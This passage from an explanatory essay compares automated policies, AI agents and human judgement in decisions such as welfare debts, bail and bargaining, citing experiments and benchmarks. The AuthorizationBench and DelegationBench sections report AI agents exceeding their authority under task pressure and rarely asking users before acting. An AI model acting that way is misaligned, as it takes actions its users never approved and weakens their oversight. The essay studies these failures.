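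The model's most important assumption is that nobody corrects anything during the game. A simulated player who underpays in round three does not notice and make up for it in round four, whereas real people do. In a 2025 experiment by Terrucha and colleagues, groups playing without delegates watched the pot and succeeded more often than groups with delegates. That experiment had a 50% risk of loss, so it does not directly contradict a model of a 90% risk. But it suggests that the model leaves out people's main strength, which is correcting shortfalls as they play.

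### When a policy copies its mistake

Each delegate in the model plays for one person, but most automated policies decide many cases, which changes the calculation. If an office has 10,000 claims to settle and its caseworkers independently get 5% of them wrong, there will be about 500 wrong decisions, almost certainly between 430 and 570. If the office instead uses a rule that has a 5% chance of containing a fault that makes every decision wrong, the expected number is still 500, but the actual number will be either zero or 10,000.

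The rule is the better choice where a single mistake can ruin the result, as in the collective-risk game, because it has a 95% chance of making none. It is the worse choice where harm grows faster than the number of mistakes. For example, an appeals office that can handle 500 complaints a year will be overwhelmed by 10,000. A claimant misjudged by one caseworker can also try again with another, but one misjudged by the rule will get the same answer everywhere.

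The number of wrong decisions depends largely on how soon someone notices the fault. If the office discovers it after 200 claims and fixes it, the expected number falls from 500 to 10. A shared fault should be easier to find than scattered ones, because it leaves the same pattern in every file, and one correction stops it everywhere. But Robodebt's fault was public knowledge within months, and the government kept the program running. A player in the game loses money if their delegate is bad, so the players had a reason to fix their delegates. The Australian officials lacked that reason because the false debts went to other people.

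### Rules against judgement

Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied whether rules make fewer mistakes than people. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing how well experts and statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that the formulas did better.

Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that even crude formulas can do better than human judgment. One example came from his own department at the University of Oregon, where professors had rated 111 graduate students some years after admission. The admissions committee's original scores correlated only 0.19 with those ratings. A formula that combined test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college, using weights estimated from data, reached 0.38. A formula that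 weighted the three equally reached 0.48.

The committee's figure comes from only 23 students, all of whom had been admitted, and leaving out rejected applicants usually lowers such correlations. But many other studies point the same way, and Dawes had a convincing explanation, that experts know what to look for but are bad at combining what they find. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded specific features, and then judged the overall severity. Their overall judgements did not predict how long patients lived. A formula using the features they had recorded did, but it needed the doctors' expertise to identify those features.

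The typical advantage of formulas over experts is modest. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies. In the rest, an institution would have gained little accuracy by replacing its experts, though it might have saved their time.

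Dawes also specified that formulas outperform people when both have the same recorded information. Meehl's example of an exception was a man who goes to the cinema every week. A formula will predict that he goes this week too, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. People who make decisions often know something that the record omits, but they also tend to think they have found such an exception when they haven't.

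Bail is a harder test because nobody can observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The promising figures from Kleinberg and colleagues come from a simulation, not from courts that followed an algorithm. A formula can also beat experts at predicting the wrong thing, as the American health score did when it predicted costs.

### People who have seen an algorithm make a mistake

People may reject an automated policy even when it does better than they do. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which participants could bet on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's. In the first, 361 people used business students' application data to predict how well the students had done. Some first saw 15 of the model's forecasts alongside the true results. Others made 15 forecasts of their own, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose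 whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus.

Participants would have earned $1.78 on average by using the model's forecasts and $1.38 by using their own. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, and they were still among the least likely to choose it. The effect also appeared in an airline traffic task, where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

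Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable, because the experimenters had described it as sophisticated and its forecasts missed a student's true rank by about 23 percentiles on average. But participants' own forecasts missed by about 27, and seeing these errors did not consistently lower their confidence in themselves. Wounded pride cannot fully explain this behavior, because people behaved similarly when the alternative to the model was a stranger's forecasts.

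The choice of comparison therefore has practical consequences. An office that expects its new rule to be perfect will probably drop it after the first embarrassing case, even if caseworkers produced two such cases a week and nobody counted them.

### Adviser, coach or delegate

People accept algorithms more readily when they can alter the output, according to later work by Dietvorst and his colleagues. The bargaining experiment in *Choose Your Agent* tested what people lose by keeping this control. Its 243 participants traded coloured chips, and each colour had a different private value for each player. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI model. The adviser proposed a move that the player could change. The coach commented on a move the player had drafted. The delegate moved for the player, who had no veto. Players could decline the help on any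 turn.

| Kind of help | Would choose it again | Change in the group's score |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | +0.006 |
| Coach | 15% | +0.026 |
| Delegate | 19% | +0.084 |

The other 21% wanted no AI at all. Groups without AI averaged a score of 0.537, where 1 is the largest possible gain from trade, and access to the delegate raised that average by about 16%.

The preference is clear, but the difference in performance is less certain. The gain from the delegate was statistically significant before correcting for tests of three kinds of help (p = 0.033), but not after (p = 0.10). The groups without AI came from an earlier experiment. Groups with optional access to the delegate scored about 0.62, while simulated groups made up entirely of AI agents scored 0.595. People and agents may complement each other, but chance may also have partly inflated the estimate.

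The researchers attribute the gap to a "human filter". Players with an adviser changed 29% of the proposals they requested, more often to make the trade smaller than larger, and most players with a coach kept their original offer. But the accepted trades that began with AI help were worth almost as much with the adviser (3.20) as with the delegate (3.29). Most of the difference came from trades that people proposed without help, which were worth 3.11 in games with the delegate and 2.68 in games with the adviser. The researchers suggest that the delegate's offers improved the whole market, but it is unclear why the adviser's similarly valuable trades did not. Time pressure may have contributed to the gap, since the AI took about 10 seconds of each 60-second turn to respond, and only players with an adviser or coach then had to read and act on the response.

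It was also reasonable for an individual to keep control. In games where the delegate was available, players who never used it to make an offer scored slightly higher than those who did (0.218 against 0.201). Better bargainers may have been more inclined to play for themselves, so this does not show that delegating lowered anyone's earnings, but the players had no strong evidence that it would raise them.

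### Testing on cases the designer did not imagine

Testing is the usual safeguard when people delegate decisions to an automated policy, but designers who write their own test cases tend to repeat their own assumptions. Ofqual, for example, assumed that teachers' rankings were perfect when it tested its grading formula.

Old decisions make good test cases because nobody selected them to suit the new rule. Running Robodebt's averaging formula on files staff had already investigated by hand would have shown how often it produced a debt where staff had found none.

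Another method is to change one fact and see whether the decision changes when it should. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) applied this method to AI agents in October. Each of its 156 short scenarios has an instruction, some context and a proposed action. A model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Ninety-six of the scenarios form pairs that differ in a single feature. In one pair, a user wants generated files cleaned out of a folder. The agent is about to move a picture to the Trash, where it can be recovered for 30 days, in one scenario and to delete it permanently in the other.

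Pochampally also wrote a crude rule that looked only for certain words, such as ones that suggest risk. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 69% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten AI models in the study. But it changed its decision in only 9 of the 48 pairs, while the models responded to the change in 22 to 34 of them. A buyer who looked only at the rate of agreement would have preferred this rule to most of the models, even though it mostly ignored the facts that mattered. Pochampally designed the rule to show this, after seeing the scenarios, but the point still holds. Pairs are also limited, because they test only the features someone thought to vary.

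### Giving examples as well as instructions

A record of what a person has chosen can make up for a vague instruction. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, past choices guided an agent slightly better than people's own prompts did. In older research on what Dawes calls bootstrapping, a researcher fits a formula to an expert's past judgements, then uses the formula in the expert's place. When Lewis Goldberg did this for 29 clinical psychologists who had diagnosed patients from a personality test, 26 of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated.

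The formula presumably outperforms the expert because it applies the expert's usual method to every case, including those the expert judged on a bad day. Sterman's fitted rules cut costs in the beer game for the same reason. They also reproduced the players' misunderstanding of the supply line, and any policy that learns from a person's choices will reproduce that person's consistent mistakes.

Results can also depend on how researchers prepare the data. Bank loan officers correctly predicted whether a firm would go bankrupt for an average of 44.4 out of 60 firms, while formulas fitted to their judgements averaged 43.3. Goldberg then rescaled the financial figures, which had some extreme values, and 72% of the new formulas beat the officers.

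### Limiting scope and keeping actions reversible

Limiting what an agent may do reduces the harm from gaps in its instructions. When models in DelegationBench judged a proposed action, every model's rate of acting fell by at least 78 percentage points if the user had limited the request, for example by asking for a review of the calendar instead of a change to it. Human annotators' votes in favour of acting fell less, from 81% to 53%.

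Making an action irreversible lowered the models' rate of acting by 17 to 63 percentage points. These figures are rough because the scenario pairs for each feature came from only three families, and about half of the pairs meant to vary reversibility or the stakes also changed something else.

Agents seem less restrained when they carry out tasks. Pochampally cites AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks based on real cases in which agents had exceeded their authority. Agents exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and did so more often under ordinary pressure to finish a task than when an attacker had planted instructions. It is therefore safer to enforce limits outside the model. An agent whose account lacks permission to delete files permanently cannot do so, however it interprets the request, and a payment card with a $1,000 limit caps spending even if the agent judges a larger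 purchase reasonable.

Such limits still have to be ones that somebody thought of. Reversibility asks less of the designer, because an undo button works on mistakes nobody predicted. Its price is often easy to calculate. Suppose the ticket to Washington costs $900, and a fully refundable one costs $960. If p is the chance that the traveller will reject the agent's choice, the refundable ticket is worth buying when:

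900 × p > 60 × (1 − p)

This is true whenever p is above 6.25%, so even modest doubts about the agent justify paying the extra. The traveller also has to check the booking before the refund expires. Many important decisions, such as jailing a defendant for a month, have no refundable version.

### Revising the policy after launch

A designer who can change a running policy does not need to foresee everything. This is probably the best reason to delegate despite the failures of foresight described earlier, though the 2024 model excludes such changes. But revision requires someone who looks for faults and wants to fix them. OpenAI paused a model that had failed in unexpected ways and wrote new tests from the failures. The officials responsible for Robodebt had just as much power to stop, but they kept the scheme running.

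Frequent revision has drawbacks too. Part of a delegate's value in the collective-risk game may be that its owner cannot abandon a good plan in anger. Dietvorst's participants abandoned a better forecaster because they saw it make ordinary mistakes. A designer can guard against both problems before launch by choosing what to measure, finding out how the people who used to make the decisions scored on the same measure, and setting how bad a result would justify a change.

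*Choose Your Agent* proposes a compromise for single decisions, in which an agent announces an action and carries it out after a short delay unless the user objects. The researchers did not test this, and they warn that a user who feels obliged to check every pending action would lose much of the benefit of delegating.

### Having the agent ask first

Questions can catch a bad decision before it does harm, but an agent that asks about everything is hardly worth having. If p is the chance that the user would object, L the loss if the agent goes ahead anyway, and c the cost of an interruption, a question is worthwhile when:

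p × L > c

A 2% chance of wasting $900 is an expected loss of $18, so most travellers would accept a ten-second question about the layover. Inverse reward design uses similar reasoning to make a robot cautious about anything its designer's reward gave no evidence about.

The agent has to estimate p and L itself, and language models do this inconsistently. In DelegationBench, equivalent wordings of a question changed one model's rate of acting by 52.5 percentage points, though Claude Opus 4.8's rate never changed by more than 4.2.

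More importantly, all ten models asked the user less often when they did the work than they had recommended when they judged proposed actions. Pochampally tested this by turning 48 of the scenarios into tasks that the models had to carry out with simulated tools, including one for asking the user a question. The rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and from 40% to 6.7% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. A company that tests its agent by showing it proposed actions will therefore probably overestimate how often the agent will check with customers.

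The reason for the drop is unclear, because the two tests differed in several ways. When judging an action, a model was shown that action and a list of responses that included asking for permission, but when doing the task it was given no proposed action and no mention of permission. Some models may have found a safer action that needed no approval, but this cannot explain the whole drop, since the models used the same tool as the proposed action in 60% to 84% of cases. The scenarios are also short and invented, and the annotators were three computer science students who often disagreed.

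Clear rules helped a great deal. Three of the models received written policies that specified when to act and when to ask, and they decided correctly at least 97% of the time. Their only errors were unnecessary questions. In the tests on European Union law, by contrast, agents often broke the law even with the text in front of them. Pochampally's rules probably worked better because they were short and gave a definite answer for each case. An instruction such as "ask before spending more than $200" should therefore work much better than "check with me if it's important", though only for the cases it covers.

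A question is also useful only if the user's answer settles it. When Pochampally replied to the agents with "Yes, go ahead with that action", 117 of 120 simple requests for permission led to the action. Questions that offered an alternative led to the action 65% of the time, and questions about timing 33%, because the agents could not tell from "yes" which option to take or when to act. In AuthorizationBench, agents that asked first exceeded their authority less often, though that may be partly because cautious agents both ask more and overstep less.

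### Human review

Governments often go further and require an official to approve each decision. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, bills and guidance documents that call for such oversight. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. The European Union's data protection law, for example, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to face significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Washington State lets its agencies use facial recognition in high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review".

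Green argues that these policies assume an ability most people lack. The great majority of studies he reviewed suggest that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask, partly because they defer too much to a machine's advice. The requirement can then do harm by reassuring the public about an algorithm that may be faulty, and by letting the vendor and the agency blame the junior official who approved the result.

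Later evidence from bail hearings mostly supports him, although the judges there erred by overruling the algorithm badly rather than by deferring to it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large American city where judges see an algorithm's recommendation and often override it. Because cases reach judges more or less at random, they could estimate what would have happened if the algorithm had chosen whom to release and had released the same share of defendants as each judge did. Overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

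The law required bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so it is harder to defend their decisions by saying they were pursuing other aims, as Virginia's judges apparently did when they showed mercy to young offenders. The results were also similar when the researchers counted only missed hearings, only new crimes or only violent crimes.

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, which is the strongest evidence against Green's position in these data. They used the information in the file much as their colleagues did and overrode the algorithm about as often, but they differed in how they used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to characteristics such as race. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk defendants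 after hearing that another defendant had committed a violent crime while on release. The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

Findings from other fields are similarly mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which managers who often overrode a hiring test ended up with worse employees. They cite another in which doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients did, perhaps because they knew when a guideline did not apply.

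A court could therefore record every override, compare the results, and leave the power to override with judges who use it well. This would take many cases per judge, since a few lucky overrides can look like skill. Judges would no doubt resist it.

Before Robodebt, the staff who investigated mismatches collected missing facts from people and employers, rather than approving a machine's answer from the same file the machine had used. The government eliminated this work when it automated the process. Such review is slow and expensive, but it can correct mistakes that rereading the original record would not reveal. A requirement for human review should perhaps specify what new information the reviewer will have.

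Green, who does not want to hand decisions to machines entirely, proposes that agencies justify each algorithm in writing before they adopt it. They would have to give evidence that the algorithm suits the decision and that any human oversight works, and they could not use it until the public had reviewed and approved the justification. This moves the human judgement from thousands of hurried approvals to one careful decision, much as programming a delegate does. It also has the same weakness, because one bad approval would affect every case. The justification also has to describe the real policy, which Robodebt's Cabinet proposal did not. If the department had published the formula, welfare charities could have objected before the first letters went out.
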